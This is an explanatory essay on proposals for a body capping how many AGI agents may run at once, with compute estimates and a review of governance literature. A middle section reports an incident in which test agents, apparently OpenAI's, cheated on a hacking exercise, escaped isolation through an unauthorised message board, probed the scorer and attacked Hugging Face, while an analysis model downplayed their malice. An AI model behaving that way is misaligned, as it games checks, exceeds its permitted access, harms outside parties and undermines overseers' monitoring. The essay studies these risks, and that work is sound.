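# Limiting the Mass Production of AGI Agents: The Idea of a Governing AGI Society and How It Could Be Designed

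## What is an AGI agent, and what would it mean to mass-produce one?

An AGI Society is a proposed body that would limit how many generally intelligent AI agents may exist or run at one time. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in the details, mainly over which people and which tasks. The limit, a population cap, would apply to the number of agents rather than to what any one agent can do. Nobody appears to have published a full design for such a body. Proposals for mixed societies of humans and AGIs, limits on computing capacity, and international AI agencies each contain parts of the idea. Its supporters disagree about whether AGIs would be members of the Society or only subject to its rules.

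The target of a cap would depend on what an AGI agent is made of and what it takes to add a second one.

### From a model to an agent

Today's AI systems start with a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by running text and practice tasks through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the trained weights can copy them like any other file and run the model on new inputs, which is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or computing capacity. The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and the speed of a chip or data centre is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

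A model alone can answer a question or summarise a document, but it needs surrounding software to carry out a long project. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls this software an "agent harness". The harness breaks the project into a series of smaller tasks that the model can handle. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses used mainly to write software. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over time and acts through tools, a network or a robot body. An AGI agent is an AGI that works in this way.

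Each running copy of a model is an instance, with its own task and working memory. A thousand instances can run on identical weights while one repairs a payroll program and another reads patent filings, and neither has access to the other's work unless someone connects them. It is hard to say where one agent ends and the next begins, because AIs can "copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a workable approximation, counting one continuously running session of a model as one agent.

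### The first copy and the copies after it

The first copy of a cutting-edge model is very expensive. Second Thoughts calls developing one a "multi-billion-dollar proposition" and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. But the resulting model is stored as a file, and copying it costs about as much as copying any other file of its size. If, for illustration, the weights consist of a trillion numbers of one byte each, a network link that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer them in about 13 minutes. Often the operator does not need another copy, because one set of weights, loaded onto a group of linked chips, can serve many instances at once, and starting another agent means opening another session.

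Makers of cars and missiles pay for steel, labour and factory time with every unit, and each finished unit continues to exist without further help from the factory. An AGI agent costs next to nothing to create but needs compute for every second it runs. As Arbel and colleagues write, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." If the operator withdraws the compute, the agent stops, but the weights and any saved memory stay on disk, so the operator can start it again later. A company could run a million agents at noon, none at midnight and a million again an hour later, without making or destroying anything a factory inspector could see. "Mass production" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase for AGI agents, because what matters is how many are running at the same time.

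*AGIs as collectives*, an essay on how large groups of AGIs might behave, argues that even a developer who trains a single AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times, because more copies do more useful work. Running more copies also spreads out the cost of training. If training cost $5 billion (again an illustration), a single agent would have to earn back the full amount, while a million agents would each have to earn back $5,000.

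Mass-producing AGI agents that act through robot bodies requires manufacturing as well as copying software. The weights can be copied freely, but a manufacturer has to build every body, with its motors, joints, sensors and battery, and even the thousandth takes materials and assembly time. A million agents that work over a network need only chips and electricity.

Chips are made in factories too. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, as the bottleneck in making AI hardware. Agents without bodies therefore also have a physical limit, but it is looser than the limit on robots, because a robot body usually houses one agent at a time, while a chip can run dozens at once and switch to an entirely different set a minute later.

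### How many agents can run at once

The size of the possible population follows from a single division. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tries to estimate how many AGIs there would be at first, gives it in words: available compute divided by the compute it takes to run one AGI. In symbols,

N = C / c

where N is the number of agents that can run at one time, C is the usable compute and c is the compute that one agent needs.

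Suppose C is 10²¹ FLOP/s and c is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Then N is 10²¹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁶, or one million agents. These are round numbers chosen to make the division easy, and they don't describe a real AGI. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections that accompanies a scenario of fast AI progress, puts the standard AI chip of 2024, NVIDIA's H100, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the example amounts to a million H100s with one agent on each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch AI data, published on 8 January 2026, that put global capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. At one agent per H100, that hardware could run 15 million agents if it did nothing else.

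C has to mean usable compute because AI companies spend much of their capacity on training the next model and on research. In estimating possible revenues, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the total serves inference for paying customers, an assumption they call conservative. The 15 million would then shrink to 3 million.

The other input, c, varies even more. NVIDIA has published its results on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at once while still giving each one its output fast enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip on the current GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200, both running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA links 72 GB300 chips into a single system, which would therefore hold about 4,100 agents. NVIDIA sells these chips,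 and a stricter speed standard would lower the figures, but a forty-fold gap between two generations of hardware is too large to put down to favourable presentation alone. The value of c therefore depends on the model, the chip and how long the user is willing to wait.

Li and Bye apply the same formula using chips instead of FLOP/s. They estimate how many GB300-class chips could be supplied with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

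They also convert the number of agents into an equivalent number of full-time workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as roughly 4.2 full-time employees. The 1.9 billion agents would therefore match the working hours of 8 billion full-time workers. The agents on top models would match 140 million to 700 million workers, which implies about 33 million to 167 million such agents. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

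Hours are a crude measure of work because, as Li and Bye acknowledge, agents can be much faster than people and the quality of their work varies. *Counting AGIs* uses output instead. If one AGI could do as much work as an average US employee, the post argues, adding 100 million of them would be roughly like doubling the country's workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. Unlike the hour count, this comparison assumes a particular level of ability.

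N is also a capacity, not a forecast, because data centres may open late and customers may not want that much machine labour at the price. If demand falls short, Li and Bye point out, the build-out would end in a glut of agents. Capacity is rising quickly, and faster than the hardware alone would suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw compute.

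### Agents running in 2026

Companies rarely publish how many agents they run, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did so in September 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time that August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This is a minimum for Claude as a whole, since it excludes Anthropic's other internal platforms and every agent its customers were running. An automatic monitor screened the agents' actions before execution and blocked roughly one in 47,000. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month, or about one every 80 seconds for each running agent.

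If a Claude agent needed no more compute than an agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight of NVIDIA's 72-chip systems could run all 30,000 agents, but it very probably needs more. Li and Bye's range for top models is about 11 to 57 times lower than their DeepSeek figure, which suggests the agents would need something like 80 to 400 systems. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's actual hardware and costs may be quite different, but even 400 systems would be a modest share of world capacity.

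Ordinary customers can now start their own fleets of agents. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with a feature called Agent Swarm, in which a main agent plans a job and divides it among sub-agents that it starts itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives the maximum as 100 sub-agents working in parallel. Kimi K2.6 raised the maximum to 300 in April, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and reports only its key conclusions, which saves space in the main agent's limited working memory. In one of the company's demonstrations, 300 sub-agents searched in parallel for the top three creators in each of 100 categories of YouTube video and assembled the results into tables.

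If a hundred customers each started a full swarm, together they would have 30,000 sub-agents running, as many as Anthropic reported on its platform. Nearly all of these sub-agents would be gone once their jobs were done. In a 2025 message that Arbel and colleagues cite, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says he expects "billions of these agents". On Li and Bye's numbers, there could be enough hardware to run that many by the end of 2027, at least for the cheaper models.

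Whether any of these systems is an AGI is disputed. One argument that some are is the length of the tasks that models can now complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures this, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. The argument against is that models still need supervision. Anthropic rated its own research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved. Mint reports that by August Claude had not reached AL5 in any of this work. In 26% of it, Claude had reached the level below, where it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

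Someone who takes "general" to mean breadth of ability might count all 30,000 of Anthropic's agents as AGI agents, while someone who also requires them to work unsupervised would count none. An agent with a narrow task can still be an AGI agent, because a short-lived sub-agent that looks up video creators may run on the same weights as one that designs an experiment. If those weights amount to an AGI, then so do both sub-agents.

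## Who has proposed such a body, and what exactly have they proposed?

An existing nonprofit called the AGI Society promotes the study of AGI and the design of AGI systems, but it has no regulatory role. It has held research conferences since 2008, according to its brochure (AGI Society, 2026), and the nineteenth was in San Francisco in July 2026. No published text appears to use the name "AGI Society" for a body that would limit the production of AGI agents.

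Researchers also use the word "society" for large groups of interacting agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats rules and governance as one of the core properties of such a society. On this view, frequent interaction alone does not make an open network of autonomous agents a society. A platform can turn its agents into one, however many there are, by setting protocols and penalising manipulation.

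*Governance by Design* (2026) goes further and specifies sixteen institutions that an internet-wide society of agents should develop. One of them, "Production", oversees the production of skills rather than agents. It checks the quality of skills and certifies what agents can do, so that malicious or unreliable skills do not spread, but these checks would not stop a developer who passed them all from starting another million agents.

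The sources that come closest to a cap are mostly older, and each has a different piece of it.

### AGIs as citizens

In *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, Salmi (2022), a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, imagines a democracy in which AGIs are citizens alongside humans. For this thought experiment, he assumes that the AGIs have their own values and goals, and some form of empathy and conscience. They elect representatives and can serve as representatives themselves. He also assumes that their political opinions stay fairly stable, since allying with a partner that could reprogram itself overnight would be risky.

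These citizens follow the rules because they depend on shared resources. The society controls the electricity supply, the communication networks and other critical infrastructure, and its members decide democratically how to divide them. An AGI that wants a larger share has to negotiate with humans and other AGIs. If it breaks the rules, the society can reduce its electricity or make it give up something else. Salmi expects the AGI to accept the punishment because resistance would bring a worse one.

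Electricity is a sensible way to control agents that can't run without it. But Salmi also argues that a computer has no interest in electricity beyond its needs, so a fine would have to cut into the power the AGI runs on. This also depends on the society keeping control of the power supply. Salmi admits that an extremist group of AGIs might seize the infrastructure, and that no system with such powerful members can be flawless.

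Salmi's main reassurance is that the AGIs would disagree with one another. Some might benefit from siding with humans on a particular issue, which would make them less likely to unite against people. His model therefore needs a large group of AGIs, and he thinks a single all-powerful one would be harder to control. A very low population cap could remove the rivalry that is supposed to protect people. But a million copies of one AGI would not be a varied group, so Salmi's reasoning supports a limit on copies of the same AGI more than a limit on AGIs in general.

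Near the end of the paper, he asks whether a million copies of an AGI would all have equal voting rights, and whether the society should somehow limit an AGI's right to make exact copies of itself, including the contents of its mind. He answers neither question and does not propose a maximum number of copies, an authority to set one or a penalty for exceeding it. A limit on exact copies would also be narrower than a cap on AGI agents, because it would not cover instances with the same weights but different memories.

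Kontio and Salmi (2024), in *Democracy and Artificial General Intelligence*, return to the idea and list five things that a mixed society would need:

1. "No AGI should be too powerful."
2. Humans and AGIs have a voting system.
3. There are forums where they can communicate.
4. AGIs understand human values and ethics.
5. Legislation defines the relations between members and allocates resources.

Kontio and Salmi explain the first requirement as ruling out one extremely powerful AGI that could dominate everyone else. It does not cap the number of AGIs, since a million modest ones would meet it, provided that they did not act as a single agent. The fifth requirement could more naturally limit numbers, because a law that allocated electricity or computing capacity would also determine how many agents could run. Kontio and Salmi do not say how a society would put any of the five requirements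 into practice. They ask again whether copies could vote, but no longer ask whether the society should limit copying.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for preventing an AGI disaster, including several for integrating AGIs into human society, and raises a serious objection to starting with citizenship. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, whatever society they join, so integration needs strong enforcement. As AGIs grow more powerful, humans and simpler AI systems could no longer provide that enforcement alone. Reliable AGIs would have to help, so someone must already know how to build them. Integration must also be gradual, because a small group of AGIs that gained power quickly could take control before any institutions were ready.

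This objection seriously weakens Salmi's model, which assumes well-behaved AGIs from the beginning. It is less of a problem for a cap in the early years, while people still run the data centres and can cut the power themselves.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also disagree with Salmi about the demand for copies. Salmi thinks reproduction would matter less to a computer because it does not age or face evolutionary pressure. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy draw on work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom to describe self-replication as useful for almost any goal, since a second copy could help an AGI finish its task even if it has no desire for offspring. Even if Salmi is right about what AGIs would want, their owners have other reasons to run more of them.

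### Limits on each agent

Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, fears AGI much less. He considers the usual extinction story a long chain of improbable events, and he spends most of the paper on which goals would make an autonomous AGI benevolent or dangerous. He still wants limits, and his simplest safeguard is to give each AGI agent a fixed budget of physical resources, such as space, time and energy. When the budget runs out, the agent may have to wait for a new command, which makes it only "semi-autonomous". A designer could also confine the agent to a particular region of space and time.

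A budget of this kind limits what one agent can do, but not how many agents there are. Suppose every agent receives 1,000 kilowatt-hours and draws one kilowatt, so that it can run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. An operator who wants a million agents running permanently only has to issue a million new budgets every six weeks. Özkural does not propose that copies share the original agent's budget. Under such a rule, if an agent split itself into a thousand copies, each could run for one hour, and copying would not increase the total energy available.

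Elsewhere in the paper, he comes closer to a collective limit. He examines the goal of maximising the number of free minds, and notes that an AI with this goal could fill the universe with identical small minds, and that even a varied population could use up resources quickly and end in conflict. He suggests a document like a constitution to define the rights and limitations of such minds and the conditions for giving them autonomy. He also briefly mentions a constraint that would "limit the resources that are used by AI's in the universe". This amounts to a cap on total consumption, but Özkural does not develop it.

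Özkural also suggests a "trans-sapient state", meaning one with more than human intelligence, to enforce common policy on AGIs that follow different moral theories. This is his closest proposal to a governing AGI society. The state is meant to encourage better behaviour, and he gives it no power over the number of agents.

A more recent proposal, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), has the same gap. It recommends enforceable ceilings on how much agency, roughly the capacity to act independently, a developer may build into an AI system. Development or deployment would have to stop at the ceiling. The paper compares these ceilings to emission standards. But ten cars that each meet the standard produce ten times the emissions of one, and a company could likewise run ten million agents that each stay just below the permitted level.

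### Limits on everyone

Rules for each agent also don't stop developers who ignore them. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger call a safeguard "local" if it affects one AI and "global" if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Making one company's AGI safe is a local solution, because another company can still build an unsafe one.

Turchin and Denkenberger sort the global solutions mainly by how many superintelligent AIs would exist. With none, governments ban the technology or otherwise prevent its use. With one, the first superintelligent AI stops anyone from creating another. With many, a network of AIs keeps a balance of power and polices any that turns rogue. They add a fourth group, in which humans become part of the AI.

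A fixed population of AGI agents, such as ten thousand, would have no obvious place in this scheme. The scheme counts AIs, while a population cap would count running instances, and a world with "one AI" might contain a million instances working for the same goals. Turchin and Denkenberger do consider regulating the number of participants in an AI arms race, but those participants are the teams that build AI, and three permitted teams could still run as many agents as their hardware allowed.

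Their discussion of how to prevent AI altogether is more useful for a cap. One method, which they take from Anthony Berglas, is to restrict access to something scarce that AI needs. Their candidates include supercomputers, programmers, technical knowledge, electricity and the internet, and they single out chip factories as the rarest, counting about 200 in the world. But they doubt that closing the factories would be enough, because existing computers are probably sufficient to create AI.

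Berglas no longer believes that anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent the creation of AGI. A cap on agents would probably depend on restricting hardware too, but preventing the first AGI is harder than limiting mass production, because one overlooked computer might be enough to defeat a ban, while a million extra agents would need a great deal of equipment. This difference shrinks as chips and software improve. If a new chip can run forty times as many agents as an old one, a limit on the number of chips will soon do little to limit the number of agents.

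None of the legal measures that Sotala and Yampolskiy cover sets a quota for running agents. The survey's suggestions for society range from doing nothing to giving up AGI research completely, and include boards that would review risky projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a treaty proposed by Grant Wilson as possibly the most detailed suggestion. Under the treaty, if a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other dangerous research, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. Sotala and Yampolskiy do point out that rapid copying might give AGIs considerable economic and political influence even without superintelligence. But the treaty and the review boards would apply to research done before any AGIs exist, rather than limit how many could run.

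Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a possible UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would set safety protocols and carry out inspections for its members, who in return would gain access to one another's results. They think it would need much faster and tighter controls than the IAEA has, which would make it "functionally equivalent to a world government". They think it might even need the authority to use cyber or nuclear weapons, and they see little chance of support for that without a spectacular accident.

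Özkural would oppose such a body even if it were possible. He calls a dictatorship by a UN-controlled AI "neither plausible nor desirable". He argues that AI is so much a part of computer science that banning AI would mean banning computer science, which he considers even less realistic than regulating encryption software. He also argues that people would not surrender their sovereignty to such an AI, and that most communities want decentralised and democratic government.

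The best reply is that a population cap requires neither a ban on AI research nor an AI that governs anyone. Scientists could continue their work, and companies could run agents up to the limit. The comparison with encryption is also weaker for large numbers of agents. Anyone can run an encryption program on a laptop, but in the earlier example a million agents needed a million H100 chips, which an inspector could find without checking any laptops.

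On sovereignty, the essay Keep the Future Human outlines a less centralised procedure. An international agency and the states that sign an agreement would jointly set limits on computation, which would then become law in those states. Monitoring hardware would report computation to its original custodian and to the agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it given strong enough safety guarantees. The essay opposes building autonomous AGI at all and proposes limiting computation instead of the number of agents, but a population cap could use the same procedure.

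Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that one uncooperative country could undermine regulation, and that AGI is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. They still support regulation, because states have successfully brought many technologies under international rules and an AGI arms race looks like one of the worst possible outcomes.

Together, these replies answer Özkural's practical argument fairly well. His political argument is harder to dismiss, because Turchin and Denkenberger, who take the danger from AI far more seriously than he does, also conclude that effective enforcement might require something close to a world government.

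### A member society or a regulator

"AGI Society" can therefore mean two different bodies. One is a member society, in which AGIs belong to the body that makes the rules and may have to limit their own copying. Salmi's democracy is the clearest example. The other is a regulator that oversees the companies and states that make or run AGIs. It counts the agents, but they need not have any rights or even know that it exists. Turchin and Denkenberger's UN agency and the procedure in Keep the Future Human follow this second model.

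Suppose the limit is one million agents and somebody starts one more. In a member society, the offender could be an AGI that copied itself, and the society might punish it by giving it less electricity. Under a regulator, the offender is the operator, who might pay a fine or lose a permit.

The regulator suits the agents of 2026 better. Anthropic decided how many Claude agents to run on its internal platform without needing their agreement. Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm is a partial exception, because the main agent starts its own sub-agents, but the company still sets the maximum. A rule addressed to the company would cover all of these agents, while a rule addressed to the agents would depend on their willingness to follow it, and Sotala and Yampolskiy give good reasons not to count on that.

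The choice would become harder if AGIs could get their own computing capacity. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that Amazon and Google rent it out by the hour, so an AGI with money could rent a large amount for a short time. A regulator could still act against Amazon or Google. But if the AGI owned the data centre, there might be no human operator to punish, and the regulator would need a way to make the AGI itself obey.

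The two forms can overlap. The survey describes Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's suggestion of a network of AGIs that would monitor other AGIs and stop any of them from suddenly gaining too much power. A regulator could use AGIs for that work without giving them a vote.

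## Why limit the number of agents, and not only what each can do?

An AGI Society, whether it is a member society or a regulator, needs a reason to limit the number of agents. AI companies already test what a model can do before they release it, and may restrict it if it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. A population cap would be a second limit, worth having only if the danger keeps growing with the number of agents even when every agent has passed its tests.

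A capability limit restricts what each agent can do, but not how many agents there are. Capping their number as well reduces risk only if ten million agents are more dangerous than ten with the same capabilities. There are four main reasons to expect this: agents can combine their abilities, identical copies tend to fail together, a fast-growing population competes with people for work and resources, and if agents can be harmed, more agents means more victims.

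### What many agents can do together

The essay *AGIs as collectives* explains the first reason by looking at humans from a chimpanzee's point of view. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of humans who learned from one another were. The essay calls a group of cooperating AGIs a "collective AGI". Its members may start out identical, and each is generally intelligent, so any of them can take on any role. They can also reorganise how they work together much more easily than the parts of a single AGI can, because training has fitted those parts tightly to one another.

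Many agents have some advantages over one even with very little organisation. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular security flaw in a day. If N agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 10% for a hundred agents and 63% for a thousand. If the finder can tell the others, they can all use the flaw. Testing any one agent would not reveal this risk, because no agent has become more capable. But a cap on numbers only helps if it is low enough. With ten thousand agents the chance is already above 99.99%, so a cap of a million would not protect against this flaw.

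The agents don't have to be AGIs themselves. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of narrower agents. In the paper's example, an agent asked for a financial analysis sends a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run the calculations, then writes the report itself. None of the four could have done the whole job alone. If enough agents with different skills can find and hire one another, the network might be able to do everything a person can.

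A cap that counted only AGI agents would not count any of the agents in such a network. The network could also become much more capable without adding any agents, since Tomašev and colleagues think a better system for distributing tasks might cause a sudden jump in capability. They suggest monitoring, among other things, how quickly an agent creates new agents. Past a certain threshold, the system would quarantine the agents involved and impose strict resource quotas on them. They do not propose a fixed limit on the number of agents.

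They also give a reason to prefer many agents to one. Overseers can inspect and restrict what passes between agents, whereas a single AGI's reasoning is internal and harder to follow. *AGIs as collectives* adds that a group may pursue goals less single-mindedly because its members can work towards different ends, but competition between them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. The essay leaves open whether a collective is more dangerous than a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work.

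### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of agents combined without anyone telling them to. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based it on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The task was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs, and many of the agents assigned to those programs began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up an unauthorised message board, which more than 50 agents found within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange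 over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided up the work. METR estimates that one agent with a large budget sent around 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn how the automatic scorer worked. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

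METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This supports the argument from collective capability quite directly, but METR adds that without more experiments it can't tell how hard those milestones were, or how far coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them. The agents never found a general way around the scorer in the period METR studied, but they did not need one, because OpenAI was not running the check they were trying to defeat. In a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had a universal cheat within four hours, when fewer than 80 of them had posted anything.

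Jack Clark, in the newsletter Import AI (2026), takes the attack as evidence that humans are "much worse than AI systems at coordinating". This goes beyond what METR found. The agents duplicated one another's work, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. METR also used other AI agents to read most of the material, and warns that those agents may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". That claim is easier to defend because it depends more on what the agents were willing to do than on how well they did it.

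The incident is weaker evidence about how many agents are too many, because nobody ran the same test with, for example, a hundred agents. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of the total. At that rate, about 60 agents in a run of 1,000 would have joined the board, roughly the number that had posted when the first cheat appeared. A much smaller population might therefore also have produced a cheat, though perhaps not a three-day attack on another company.

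The end of the attack is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of the number of agents. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, probably because of an outside process, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply before the company locked out the rest the next day. But the 11 most important coordinators also stopped, and the attack had not been producing useful clues, so the fall can't be attributed only to there being fewer agents.

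If the isolation had worked, the same tens of thousands of agents could not have formed a group. Restricting communication is therefore the more direct remedy. However, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A cap on the number of agents would be a second safeguard if the barriers between them fail again.

### Copies that fail together

The number of agents matters even if they never communicate, as long as they all run on the same weights. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of doing something harmful when it receives a certain unusual request. If the agents fail independently, about ten will do it, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 will. If they are perfect copies and receive the request in identical circumstances, there is a 99% chance that none will do it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average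 is ten in both cases, but a company can plan for ten failures much more easily than for a thousand at once.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they have different tasks and memories. For N agents that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have a correlation of ρ between any two agents, the variance in the number of failures is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3 when ρ is zero and about 32 when ρ is 0.1. A modest similarity between agents can therefore make very large failures much more likely, and this effect grows with N.

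The Hugging Face incident is consistent with this. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined in. But they had all been reading the same board, so they may have influenced one another as well as sharing the same tendencies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, points to an exception, an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

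Monitors can share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. The other 5% or so of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used to analyse the transcripts. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the action. METR found no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but it could not rule out that the model had been deceptive elsewhere in the analysis.

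This is a problem for any safety system that uses several layers of AI oversight. Tomašev and colleagues recommend layered defences, but note that these work well only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. They also point out that agents can act together without exchanging messages, as pricing algorithms do when each learns from the market to keep prices high.

A cap on the total number of agents would limit the size of a joint failure, but not its likelihood. A limit on each lineage, meaning all the agents copied or derived from the same original, would do more. The 1,000 agents could be divided into ten unrelated lineages of 100, each with its own 1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one lineage fails would then rise from 1% to almost 10%, but each failure would involve only 100 agents. That could be a bad exchange if society can absorb the failures, but it would be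 a very good one if 1,000 agents could make a failure irreversible and 100 could not.

### Competition for work and resources

The third reason for a cap is that agents could multiply far faster than people, and it would hold even if every agent did exactly what its operator wanted. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, quotes Shulman and Bostrom as writing that the number of digital minds could "grow exponentially or super-exponentially, until limited by other constraints". If a population of one million agents doubled every month, it would reach four billion within a year. A human population can't grow that fast, since a new worker takes about two decades to raise.

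The effect of agents on wages depends on how many there are as well as what each can do. Suppose an agent can do an hour of bookkeeping for $1 and a person charges $30. If operators can add agents freely, they will do so until the price approaches $1 an hour, which few people could live on. If a cap keeps the number of agents below what customers want, some of the work still goes to people at something like the old price, and whoever holds the permits to run agents keeps most of the difference between that price and $1. A cap can therefore protect some bookkeepers without making agents bad at bookkeeping, which is the only way a capability limit could protect them. However, it also makes services more expensive for everyone else.

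Competition for electricity and computing is a weaker reason to limit the number of agents. In a small example of this competition, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in a shared service inside OpenAI on 4 July, just before the Hugging Face attack. But agents differ enormously in how much they use, and a thousand small ones may draw less power than a single large one. If the worry is electricity, it makes more sense to tax or ration electricity. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar charges for agents that use excessive computing or flood shared databases with redundant text, and perhaps very small taxes on transactions between agents.

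The doubling may also stop early or never happen. Tomašev and colleagues compare AI with electricity and information technology, which spread slowly because businesses had to reorganise before they could benefit. They add that standard ways of connecting agents could remove much of this delay.

### If agents can be harmed

The fourth reason is that the agents themselves might be wronged. Nobody knows whether an AI system can have experiences or interests that matter morally. If some can, running a million of them in bad conditions would repeat the same wrong a million times.

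Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries to estimate how many such systems there might be. To avoid deciding which of them are really conscious, Shiller defines a digital mind by five observable traits:

- consistent goals or desires
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in a complex environment
- the ability to learn and change
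- general intelligence or flexibility

A system doesn't need all five traits to qualify. It gets 1 to 3 points for each trait, and its "mindedness" is n²/225, where n is its total, so the maximum of 15 points gives 100%. Shiller gives virtual friends, chatbots that people use for companionship, 14 points, or a mindedness of 87%. Many AGI agents would probably qualify as digital minds, but a virtual friend could qualify without being an AGI.

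Shiller then makes two separate estimates. For the first, based on demand, Shiller considers possible uses, such as friends, therapists, robot pets and office workers, and projects how many people would adopt each. For the second, based on supply, Shiller projects the world's AI computing capacity, assumes that a small share goes to digital minds, and divides that share by the computing one mind needs.

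| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.66 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 62.6 billion | 2.24 billion | 249 billion |

The ranges are so wide that the table's reasoning is more useful than any single number in it. The moderate supply estimate assumes that 0.01% of computing capacity goes to digital minds, and raising the share to 1% would multiply every figure in that column by 100. Both supply estimates base the computing needed per mind on Llama-2 7B, a small language model. An AGI agent would probably need much more, which would reduce the totals. The summaries also differ. Shiller's abstract gives a figure of hundreds of millions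 by 2050, while the report's executive summary gives hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050.

Shiller expects demand to limit the number of minds before computing power does, so hardware alone may not keep the population small. But these figures count minds in use over a year, while a population cap would count agents running at one time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. If all 253 million minds in the median estimate for 2035 were virtual friends, and their use were spread evenly over the week, only about 9 million would be running at any moment, so a cap of 10 million would not prevent any of them from being created.

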